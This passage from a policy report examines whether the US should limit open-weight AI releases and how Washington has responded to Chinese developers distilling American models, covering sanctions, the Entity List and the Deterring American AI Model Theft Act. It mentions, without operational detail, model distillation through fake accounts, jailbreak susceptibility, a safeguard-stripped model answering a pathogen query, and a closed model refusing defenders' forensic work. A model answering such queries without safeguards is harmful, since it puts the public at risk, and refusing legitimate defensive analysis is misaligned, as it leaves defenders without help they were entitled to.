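However, bought conversations are worse training data than a copier's own campaign would produce. The buyer gets answers to whatever relay customers asked, but it may want thousands of examples of one skill its model lacks.

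## Would limiting US open-weight releases slow Chinese developers?

Bans and filters stop working once a company publishes a model's weights, because it can no longer see who is using the model. Some policymakers therefore want the US government to limit which models American companies may release openly. Such limits would probably have slowed some Chinese developers in 2023, when Meta's Llama was well ahead of their own open models. The same limits would do much less in late 2026, because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese.

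### The argument for limits

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. The argument for limiting US releases is that Chinese developers have built on American open models and would be slower without them.

Hardly anyone disputes that developers lose control of model weights once they release them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July open letter with more than 200 signatories, including Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Google, opposes a ban on open weights but accepts that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". In 2023, Meta gave the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, but a copy appeared on a file-sharing network within about a week and kept spreading despite Meta's takedown requests.

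Chinese developers have clearly used American open models. It is harder to determine whether they would have been slower without them, and the answer has changed since 2023.

### Llama in China

Some Chinese groups built on Llama's weights. In April 2023 one team released Chinese-LLaMA, which added about 20,000 Chinese tokens to the model's vocabulary and continued its pretraining on Chinese text. The team got a usable Chinese-language model without paying to pretrain one from scratch.

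Larger Chinese companies mostly borrowed Llama's architecture (the layout of its calculations) and trained their own weights. Baichuan did this in June 2023, and DeepSeek and the start-up 01.AI did it later that year. 01.AI drew criticism when an outside developer noticed that its Yi-34B model matched Llama's layout except for a few renamed parts. Borrowing an architecture reduces the need for experiments, but the borrower still needs chips, data and engineers for a full training run. Llama's design also drew on Chinese research, since its method of tracking word order came from Zhuiyi, a Shenzhen company that published it in 2021.

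Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* recounts a case that alarmed Washington. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military use, which Meta's terms forbade. They had used a 13-billion-parameter version and about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the case showed the need for the ENFORCE Act. The bill, which Congress didn't pass, could have effectively stopped American companies from releasing open-weight models.

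The model had 13 billion parameters, which was small even then, and nothing in the report suggests that the tool was good. The case shows that a licence can't keep weights from an army, but it's weak evidence that the army gained much from them.

In mid-2023 Llama 2 was far ahead of Baichuan's first model, though the largest Llama 2 model was also ten times the size. A ban on Llama's release would probably have delayed small Chinese groups by months and large companies by less, since the large companies were already training their own models. Nobody has measured either effect.

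By January 2025, Chinese developers had good open models of their own. DeepSeek built R1 on its own V3 model. With R1, it released six smaller models trained on R1's reasoning, four based on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Llama. Without Llama, DeepSeek would have lost two of the six smaller models.

### One open model on Moonshot's list

In the joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI list 18 American models that they say Moonshot distilled to improve its own models' reinforcement learning, software engineering and mathematics, among other things. Seventeen are closed, and the other is gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025.

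OpenAI published gpt-oss under a licence that lets anyone use it for almost any purpose, so Moonshot needed no fake accounts and broke no terms when it trained on the model's outputs. The agencies still list gpt-oss among the targets of "malicious" distillation.

They don't say how much data Moonshot took from gpt-oss-20b or what it was for. Moonshot may have used the model because it is cheap to run in bulk and shows its full reasoning, although DeepSeek-R1 also shows its full reasoning. Gpt-oss-20b has about a fiftieth as many parameters as Moonshot's Kimi K2, so it was probably convenient rather than essential. If Washington had blocked its release, Moonshot would have lost one of 18 teacher models, and not the best one.

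### When a limit would matter

A limit on open releases slows followers only if the American model is better, in some respect they need, than the best open model already public. If it isn't, they can download the better one. Improvement over time puts a rough ceiling on what a limit can buy:

time bought ≤ (score of the US model − score of the best public open model) ÷ yearly rate of improvement

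Kimi K3 scores 158 on the ECI, and the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. Suppose that an American company wants to release an open model that scores 160:

(160 − 158) ÷ 14 = 1/7 of a year, or about seven weeks

If the American model scored 155, limiting its release would not slow Chinese developers. The estimate assumes that open models keep improving at the frontier's pace and that a single number can measure ability. A Chinese developer with an unreleased model better than any public one would gain less from the American model than the estimate implies.

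In late 2026 few American open models could pass this test. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models, and all four are Chinese. MiMo, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, is also near the top of general rankings. OpenAI described the larger gpt-oss model as roughly level with o4-mini, its small reasoning model from April 2025. Kimi K3 is about level with GPT-5.5, which came out a year after o4-mini.

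This could change, partly because many people in Washington want it to. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security and against distillation. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. The think tank says these models must be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property, and it calls the range that meets all three conditions narrow.

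The range of US open-weight releases that could win customers from Moonshot without Moonshot learning much from them may be narrower than the proposal suggests, since Moonshot can learn from a model that clearly beats Kimi K3 on ability. But a bank might prefer an American model that merely equals Kimi K3, because it trusts the supplier or because the model is smaller and cheaper to run. Moonshot would lose customers to that release and learn almost nothing from it.

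China could also restrict its own open-weight releases. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list, including the weights of some large models. The restriction would cover models trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Kimi K3 meets the size threshold. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must already register covered technologies while the commerce ministry considers comments on the draft.

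If China's proposed export controls led Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models, American open models would become more valuable to smaller Chinese developers, who now build on Kimi or GLM for free. The large companies would still have their own weights. The draft also promises quick procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports, so Beijing may not intend to end open releases. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights were public within days of the announcement.

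### Architecture, recipes and hacking

An American model could be worse than Kimi K3 overall and still contain something Moonshot wants. Anyone who downloads a model also gets its architecture, because the software needs it to run the model. A small open model could therefore reveal a technique that its developer also uses in its closed frontier models. A company can avoid this by building its open models from techniques that are already public. Gpt-oss had a mostly conventional design, so it revealed little.

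Training recipes are easier to withhold because developers can release a model's weights without them. The best recipes belong to the closed frontier companies, which rarely publish them. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases the data and code behind its Olmo models, is among the American groups that publish the most. A follower whose own model is much stronger than Olmo 3 might have no use for the model but still be interested in its recipe because of its efficiency.

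However, Chinese developers also publish recipes, and American ones use them. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning builds on GRPO, a method DeepSeek published in February 2024. Fedasiuk points out that R1's efficiency gains came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot developed its own way of running swarms of agents. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, links China's open approach partly to American chip controls. Companies short of chips have a strong reason to share ways to use fewer. If American groups stopped publishing, Chinese developers would lose some useful papers but could still read one another's.

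Hacking is the strongest exception, because open models still trail closed ones in this skill by about half a year. An American company that published weights with frontier hacking skills would give every follower those skills at once. Limiting such a release would therefore affect both followers and anyone else who might misuse the model.

Companies already limit open-weight releases on their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with its own closed o3 and with Chinese open models including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. The altered model did worse than o3 and at most slightly better than existing open models in biology, which helped persuade OpenAI to publish. Deciding whether withholding a model would slow followers requires much the same comparison. Meta has also held back a recent model, judging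 it "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*.

### What Washington has decided so far

The US government has repeatedly considered limits on open weights and declined to impose them. In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommended against restricting them for the time being. It wanted the government to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. The report's chapter *Geopolitical Considerations* warned that rival countries could use American models to improve their military and intelligence capabilities, "perhaps substantially". It also listed benefits, such as closer cooperation with allies and developing countries.

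In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the first export controls on model weights. They covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but not published weights. The essay *The open weight paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's reason for the exemption, that the benefits of open-weight models "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". It calls the rule largely symbolic, partly because of this exemption. A company that needed a licence to send its weights to a Chinese customer could have avoided the requirement by publishing them.

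The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open one. This was sensible because a foreign developer could already download a better model. Limiting a weak open model is pointless for the same reason. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

That July the administration went further and promoted open models in a section of its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports that, according to the plan, these models have "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers worldwide could come to depend on American ones. Some officials worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models.

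The next round of rules also left out open models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release. Officials told companies in August that it would cover only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials were considering adding open ones. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* quotes Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as saying that open-source AI has a "tremendous role", and reports that some officials had considered restrictions.

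Proposals in Congress would add some AI rules and override others. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House bill from November, the American AI Security Act, would make developers give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The review would take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and would check for capabilities that help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The bill went to two committees.

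Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In a November report on American companies' reliance on Chinese models, two House committees called for a stronger American open-weight industry.

None of these proposals aims mainly to keep American open models from Chinese developers. The Senate draft and the NSA review could still have that effect if the government judged a model too dangerous and Chinese developers wanted to use it.

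### Bans, delays, thresholds and secrecy

People who favour limits can mean quite different rules:

| Limit | What followers would lose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on open-weight releases | Any US open model, useful or not | The whole US open-weight industry |
| Delayed release | A better US model, for the length of the delay | Models that are out of date when they appear |
| Capability threshold | Only models above a set level of ability | Testing, and disputes about the level |
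| Withheld training details | Recipes and data, but not the architecture | Research that others can't reproduce |

A ban on US open-weight releases is the easiest limit to enforce. But it is the hardest to justify, because in late 2026 it would mostly stop releases that Chinese developers don't need. It would also cover models small enough to run on a personal device, and banning those would do nothing to slow the Chinese developer Moonshot.

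Even a short delay could be effective. At 14 points a year, the open frontier rises about 2.3 points in 60 days, the longest review period in the House bill, so a two-month wait would erase the two-point lead in the example above. But it would also erase the model's appeal to customers, who could by then get an equally good Chinese one. A fixed delay is also too short for a model six months ahead and pointless for one that's already behind.

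A rule could set its threshold relative to existing open models, so that a company could publish anything that gives no large advantage over them but would need permission for the rest. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes something similar on safety grounds, with tiers of openness that depend on risk assessments and demonstrated safety. But someone would have to run the tests, and a developer might get a different result by prompting the model better. The threshold would also move whenever a Chinese company released a stronger open model, so an American company couldn't know a year ahead whether it would need permission.

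Companies can already withhold training details without a new law. A law requiring everyone to withhold them would mostly affect universities and non-profits like the Allen Institute, whose purpose is to let others check and repeat their work.

### What limits would cost

American start-ups already depend heavily on open models, mostly Chinese ones. The House committees found that 60% of American requests on the router OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models in August 2026 (reported in Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). They also found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility", while it could adapt open ones as it liked.

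Companies that already use Chinese open models would lose little at first if Washington banned American ones, but they would lose the chance of an American alternative. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance argued to lawmakers in December that open models lower costs across many industries.

Government agencies could be worse off than start-ups. The China FIREWALL Act, another 2026 bill, would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. If Congress passed that bill and also restricted American open releases, agencies might have no strong open model to use. Some agencies, including the military, want models they can run on their own computers without sending data to a company.

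Security teams have a similar need. After a cyberattack on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. A closed model refused to help because its safeguards treated the material as dangerous. The team used an open model instead, reconstructed the attack within hours and kept the evidence on its own systems, according to Townhall's *America Won't Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026), an opinion column. This is a good example of how open models are useful, but a closed model with an exception for trusted defenders could also have done the job, and the example doesn't show that the model had to be American.

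Relying on Chinese models also has risks. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which Chinese models were much easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones, and several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. Researchers who study the inner workings of models need weights, so they would face the same choice. They could learn a lot from Qwen, but less about the models that most Americans use.

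Limiting US open-weight releases would reduce American influence abroad. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March as Japan's largest model with some government funding, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, though it notes that downloads don't translate directly into products or revenue. It concludes that American limits would shift global use towards China without slowing Chinese progress.

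This influence is limited because Beijing can't recall DeepSeek V3 from Rakuten, just as Meta couldn't recall Llama from the Chinese army. But Rakuten will want the next version, and China's draft export rules would give Beijing some say over who gets it.

### Who wants limits and who doesn't

Companies that oppose limits usually stand to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Google sell access to them through their clouds. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". CNAS (2026), a security think tank, quotes him critically and notes that the industry's open letter does not mention China. Its signatories ask for more computing power for researchers and targeted action against unlawful copying.

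OpenAI signed the letter but has also lobbied privately to restrict Chinese open models, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The two positions are compatible, and both suit a company that releases some open models and loses customers to cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, has also lobbied for restrictions, according to the same report. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory safety reviews for both open and closed models.

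Some researchers without an obvious commercial stake also oppose limits. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to US leadership in AI. That seems too strong, since the US leads in closed models and its open ones are already behind. But the argument is broadly right, because limits would weaken American open models and Chinese developers have little to learn from the existing ones.

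The best argument for limits is that a US company under pressure to beat Kimi might publish a future model close to the frontier. Congress, the White House and much of the industry already want stronger American open models. A Chinese developer with weights like Claude Fable 5's would gain more than the roughly four months by which Fable led Kimi K3. It could query the model without limits or account bans, read all its reasoning and fine-tune it directly. No later policy change could undo the release. A threshold that applied only to models well ahead of the best open one would cover this case and have almost no downside today.

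Safety is a second reason to limit open-weight releases, though most people who raise it are not thinking about followers. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. The article argues that the government should ban dangerous models that fail its reviews. Washington could stop the release of an American model, but it could at most restrict the use of a Chinese one inside the United States.

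## What has the US government done, and what more could it do?

By early December 2026, the US government had accused several Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation, advised American companies on how to resist it and threatened the developers with sanctions, but there was no public sign that it had punished any of them for distillation. The president already has the power to punish them, but in at least one case officials reportedly held back to avoid a fight with Beijing. Every legal tool also has a gap. For example, putting a laboratory on the Entity List doesn't by itself stop an American company from selling it access to a model.

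### The steps so far

| Date in 2026 | Step | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| 15–22 April | Representative Bill Huizenga introduces H.R. 8283, a bill against unauthorised distillation, and a House committee approves it | No sign that either chamber has passed it |
| 23 April | White House memo promises help for US companies and action against copiers | Some help given, no penalties announced |
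| June | Reuters reveals a hold on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms | Apparently still on hold |
| July | US officials raise distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu | No concrete Chinese commitments |
| 22–23 July | White House accuses Moonshot over Kimi K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatens sanctions | Moonshot denies it, and the threat appears unused |
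| September | NSA, FBI and CISA publish their joint advisory | Advice that companies can ignore |
| 22 October | Two House members introduce the AI Cyber Defense Act | In committee |
| 19 November | Rule on overseas data centres takes effect | In force |
| 18–19 November | Presidents Trump and Xi meet at the APEC summit in Shenzhen | General promise to cooperate on AI |

*White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes four plans in the April memo. The government would tell American companies about attempts to distil their models, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to "hold foreign actors accountable". The September advisory carries out much of the first three plans by naming developers, describing their methods and recommending defences. The companies had already started sharing information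 with each other by April. Only the fourth plan could hurt a Chinese laboratory, and it has produced little beyond warnings.

DeepSeek is the clearest case of officials holding back. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says that in 2025 a committee of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. A listing normally follows such a vote, but the administration didn't go ahead because it was wary of escalating tensions with Beijing. A senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations, and the known case against the company isn't mainly about copying. If that accusation didn't lead to a listing, distillation alone seems unlikely to.

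The accusation over Kimi K3 in July was the first to link a particular Chinese model to a particular American one. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) treated it as an escalation. Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The short time between the two models' releases gives Moonshot's explanation some support.

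Bessent wrote the next day that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that crosses into theft of intellectual property. Little had followed by 17 November. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation that day, the department pointed to earlier statements, including Bessent's post from four months before (Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026, carrying a Reuters report).

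### Why a listed laboratory can still buy answers

Exporters need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a company on the Entity List, and the Commerce Department usually turns applications down. The requirement also covers many foreign products made with American technology. Listing doesn't freeze a company's money or ban people from doing other business with it.

Zhipu shows what this means for an AI laboratory. The Commerce Department listed it in January 2025, saying that its AI research helped to modernise China's military. Anthropic refuses to sell to Zhipu under its own policy. But suppose that another American developer, with no such policy, wanted Zhipu as a customer:

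| What the American company supplies | Does the listing require a licence? |
|---|---|
| A server shipped to Beijing | Yes |
| A copy of its private software | Yes |
| A closed model's weights | Yes |
| An open-weight model that anyone can download | No, because the rules exempt published software |
| Answers from a model running in Virginia | Not by itself |

In the last case, the chips, software and weights stay in Virginia, while Zhipu sends a question and receives text. In a 2009 opinion on cloud computing, the Commerce Department reasoned that a company selling computing capacity over the internet isn't exporting the computers. That reasoning extends fairly naturally to a chatbot.

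However, the rules can also cover a model's answers. If the model writes a new program for Zhipu, the developer has arguably sent software to a listed company. Separate rules forbid Americans to support certain weapons and military-intelligence work in China, whether or not the customer is on the list. Many companies would refuse a listed customer to be safe. But that would be their choice, and OpenAI and Google have shown that they will sell to Chinese groups on a Pentagon blacklist when the law allows it.

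A listing makes computing power harder to get, but the effect is limited because the most advanced American chips already need a licence for any buyer in China. It would matter more for chips that Washington has decided to allow, such as Nvidia's H200. Zhipu has continued to do well. It sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by October its GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model in Epoch AI's estimate of hacking skills. It might have done better without the listing, so its success doesn't prove that the listing had no effect.

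A listing also covers only the legal entity it names. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended listings to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones, then suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China. During the suspension, a supplier can sell to a listed company's unlisted subsidiary in Singapore, provided the goods don't go on to the parent. With or without the change, listings don't stop a laboratory from buying Claude through 5,000 fake accounts, because Anthropic doesn't know it is selling to that laboratory.

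### Financial sanctions

Blocking sanctions would close the gap for web services. If the Treasury Department put Moonshot on its list of blocked companies, Americans would have to freeze any Moonshot property they held and stop nearly all dealings with it, including selling it an API subscription. The block would automatically extend to any company at least half owned by Moonshot. Foreign banks would probably drop Moonshot too, because they could lose access to dollars if they helped it.

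The US government doesn't need a new law to impose sanctions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block foreign companies' property after declaring a national emergency, and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, provides for sanctions on foreigners responsible for significant theft of American trade secrets. Bessent's condition that the conduct must amount to theft of intellectual property fits the second law well, but no American court appears to have decided whether distilling a model through its API steals a trade secret. The Treasury could impose sanctions without first settling that question in court. A sanctioned company could sue afterwards, though courts usually defer to the government on sanctions.

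The larger difficulty is the size of some targets. Anthropic attributes far more copying to Alibaba than to anyone else. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, American funds own many of them, and its shopping sites serve buyers and sellers around the world. Blocking it would hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI. The Treasury could block Moonshot or MiniMax with much less disruption, so sanctions would probably fall on smaller companies first. It could also sanction relay operators, which would provoke Beijing less than blocking a famous laboratory.

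Sanctions might not keep Americans from using a sanctioned laboratory's models either. The 1977 law doesn't let the president restrict trade in "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that limit when they blocked the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok. An American company running Kimi K3 could argue that the limit also protects a file anyone can download. The company might lose, because software isn't obviously the same as a film or a book, but Moonshot's existing weights would remain available during the case.

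### Laws that make companies check their customers

Neither the Entity List nor sanctions help a company that doesn't know who its customer is. The government could require AI companies to identify their customers, as it requires banks to.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, keep records such as payment details and internet addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The rule would also have required the cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office a year later.

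That proposal would have done little about distillation because it covered companies that rent out computing power for customers to run their own software. Customers of ChatGPT or Claude only send questions to someone else's software, so the proposal probably would not have covered OpenAI and Anthropic, at least for their chatbots and APIs. A new rule would have to cover AI services by name, as well as the routers that pass requests between customers and models.

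A rule requiring AI companies to check their customers would help most if it covered ownership as well as identity, because Google and OpenAI don't refuse customers for having Chinese parent companies. It would also stop careful companies from losing customers to careless ones. But copiers already recruit people in poorer countries to pass checks with genuine documents. Each check makes accounts more expensive, which hurts copiers much more if AI companies also ban the accounts within hours. A law requiring checks only at sign-up would mostly burden honest customers.

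### Licences for using a model

The government could also require American companies to get a licence before they let certain foreigners use a powerful model. This requirement would cover the model's answers as well as its weights, which would close the gap in the Entity List. The January 2025 rule on model weights was narrower because it didn't control who could send questions to a model that stayed in the United States.

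The closest thing to a trial of licensing came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department put export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department later lifted the restrictions, so the episode is weak evidence of how a permanent system would work. But it shows that a company may have to cut off all its customers if it can't reliably tell which ones are permitted. Licences would therefore need good identity checks, and would fail where those checks fail, such as when people connect through relays or use borrowed documents.

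The legal basis would also be uncertain. Export law mainly covers things that leave the country, so the government would have to argue that using a model remotely counts as an export. It has become more willing to regulate remote use, and its November rule on overseas data centres limits Chinese companies' access to some remote computing services. But those services depend on American chips that have already left the country, so the government would need a different argument for a model hosted in the United States.

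Licensing would affect far more people than the laboratories. If a hospital in Brazil had to wait three months for permission to use an American model, it could download Kimi K3 the same day instead. A narrower rule could cover only sales of the strongest models to customers under Chinese or Russian control, which would be close to writing Anthropic's ownership policy into law.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

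Congress's main proposal is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China. It would create a new category of wrongdoing, the "model extraction attack", and apply existing penalties to it.

The bill defines the attack as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The copier must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms that specifically forbid training on outputs. Officials could infer the copier's purpose from the volume and pattern of its requests, its use of coordinated accounts, or a match between its requests and another model's development timetable. Anthropic used much the same evidence when it accused MiniMax.

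Suppose that the bill had become law on 31 December 2026. The April text sets this timetable:

- By 29 June 2027 (180 days), the State Department would identify foreign companies that carry out such attacks or sell the fraudulent accounts behind them.
- By 29 July 2027 (210 days), the committee that controls the Entity List would vote on whether to add the attackers, and the Commerce Department would publish advice on defences.
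- The State Department would also keep a public list of attackers, and the president could block their property.

The bill repeats steps that have already failed to produce a penalty. It would require the committee to decide whether an attacker should be listed, but the committee already approved listing DeepSeek, and the administration chose not to act. Nothing in this part of the bill would force the administration to act. The bill would also permit sanctions without requiring them. The public list would add an official label, but the September advisory already names six Chinese developers.

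The compulsory vote would also be narrow, covering only attacks that take place after the State Department finishes its first assessment. If the department used all its time, only attacks in the following 30 days could count before the deadline, which would exclude the campaigns of 2026. This may be deliberate, since it gives developers a chance to stop. The sanctions power would cover older attacks, and the committee could still vote on them under its existing authority.

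The bill's definitions would not cover some copying. They include only closed models, so Moonshot's alleged use of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b would not count, although the advisory criticises it. They also include only foreign companies, so they leave out American companies that distil one another's models, and a reseller that set up its shell company in Delaware might not count as a provider of fraudulent accounts.

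In another respect the definition is very broad, because what counts as an attack can depend on a private company's terms of service. Under SpaceXSI's strict terms, a British start-up that trained a spam filter on Grok's answers without permission would meet the bill's definition, and the US government could in principle sanction it. Sanctions would be unlikely in such a case, but a company could widen the conduct that the law punishes by rewriting its terms, without Congress's approval.

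Supporters expect more from the bill. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group that favours a tougher line on China, argues that distillation lets Chinese companies get around chip controls and that the penalties would make attacks "cost more than they yield". That depends on presidents using the penalties. The CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a cost estimate from Congress's budget office, expects the bill to affect "very few additional people and entities". It estimates that the extra work would require the equivalent of five full-time employees and cost $35 million up to 2031, about $7 million a year. Even a few well-chosen penalties could matter, though, because only about half a dozen laboratories are at issue.

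The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, a week after Huizenga introduced it. The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283 · 119th Congress · House* counts 21 cosponsors, two of them Democrats. In June Huizenga tried to attach it to the annual defence act, which Congress nearly always passes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) gives the leading role to the Commerce Department instead of the State Department but otherwise changes little. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate was stuck on whether to begin debate. The technology provisions described in the article don't include Huizenga's text.

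In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill and the government to put the accused laboratories on the Entity List. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to introduce it again.

Other proposals are softer or less far along. In April, a report from Moolenaar's committee recommended that the Justice Department consider prosecutions and that the Commerce Department consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The AI Cyber Defense Act would have the government's standards institute, NIST, write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation, though MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that the bill sets no deadline. NIST would also have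 to agree with industry on a definition of a distillation attack, which would be useful to every other policy here.

### Beijing's answer

China's Commerce Ministry has publicly and flatly denied the accusations. After the White House memo in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington complained of "unjustified suppression" and credited China's progress to its own work and to international cooperation.

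Chinese officials were more flexible in private, if the American account is right. At the July meetings in Chengdu, US Commerce Department officials warned that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where the conduct was theft, but made no concrete commitments. China's internet regulator didn't respond to questions about the reply.

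The offer may achieve little, because the two governments don't agree on what counts as theft. Beijing could prosecute someone who stole a model's weights or a company's internal documents and still take no action against distillation. But the offer could still lead to action against the use of stolen cards and false identities, which is hard to defend as standard practice.

Beijing has also threatened to retaliate. In September it warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, as Martindale reported. In November the Commerce Ministry made a similar threat over the new chip restrictions. China can hurt American industry outside AI because it dominates the supply of rare earths and several other minerals that manufacturers need. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero,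 who thinks new Chinese controls on rare earths would end the trade truce. The risk of retaliation gives the administration a good reason to be careful about DeepSeek, whatever it thinks of the evidence.

Neither government announced an agreement on distillation after Trump and Xi met for about an hour at APEC on 19 November, the day the data-centre rule took effect. According to the Chinese account, both sides pledged more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the chip curbs among the things that could still upset relations.

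The timing of the data-centre restrictions suggests that Washington is more willing to anger Beijing over computing power than over copying. It announced them two days before the summit began, but had left DeepSeek off the Entity List for more than a year. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the truce runs until 10 January 2027. Officials who wanted to keep the truce would have a reason to delay any listing until after that date.

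Washington could ask Beijing to close the largest transfer stations, which are already illegal in China. This is a smaller request than asking for an admission about distillation, since Beijing would only be enforcing its own rules. Closing them would make copying slower and more expensive, but ordinary users would also lose access. There is no public sign that either government has proposed this.

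## Should companies or the law decide who gets access?

A company that refuses Chinese-linked customers bears the whole cost of doing so, while a would-be copier can usually turn to another company's model. A law could bind every American seller at once, but it would take longer, and the US government might give it up in talks with China. The case for a law is strongest if it only bans sales to named copiers, and much weaker if it requires licenses for AI use in general.

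### The cost of acting alone

Anthropic estimated that its ownership rule cost it a few per cent of revenue at first. If the rule slows Chinese developers, every American AI company benefits, including those that still sell to Alibaba's Singapore arm. Economists call this a collective-action problem, because each company would prefer that the others give up the revenue.

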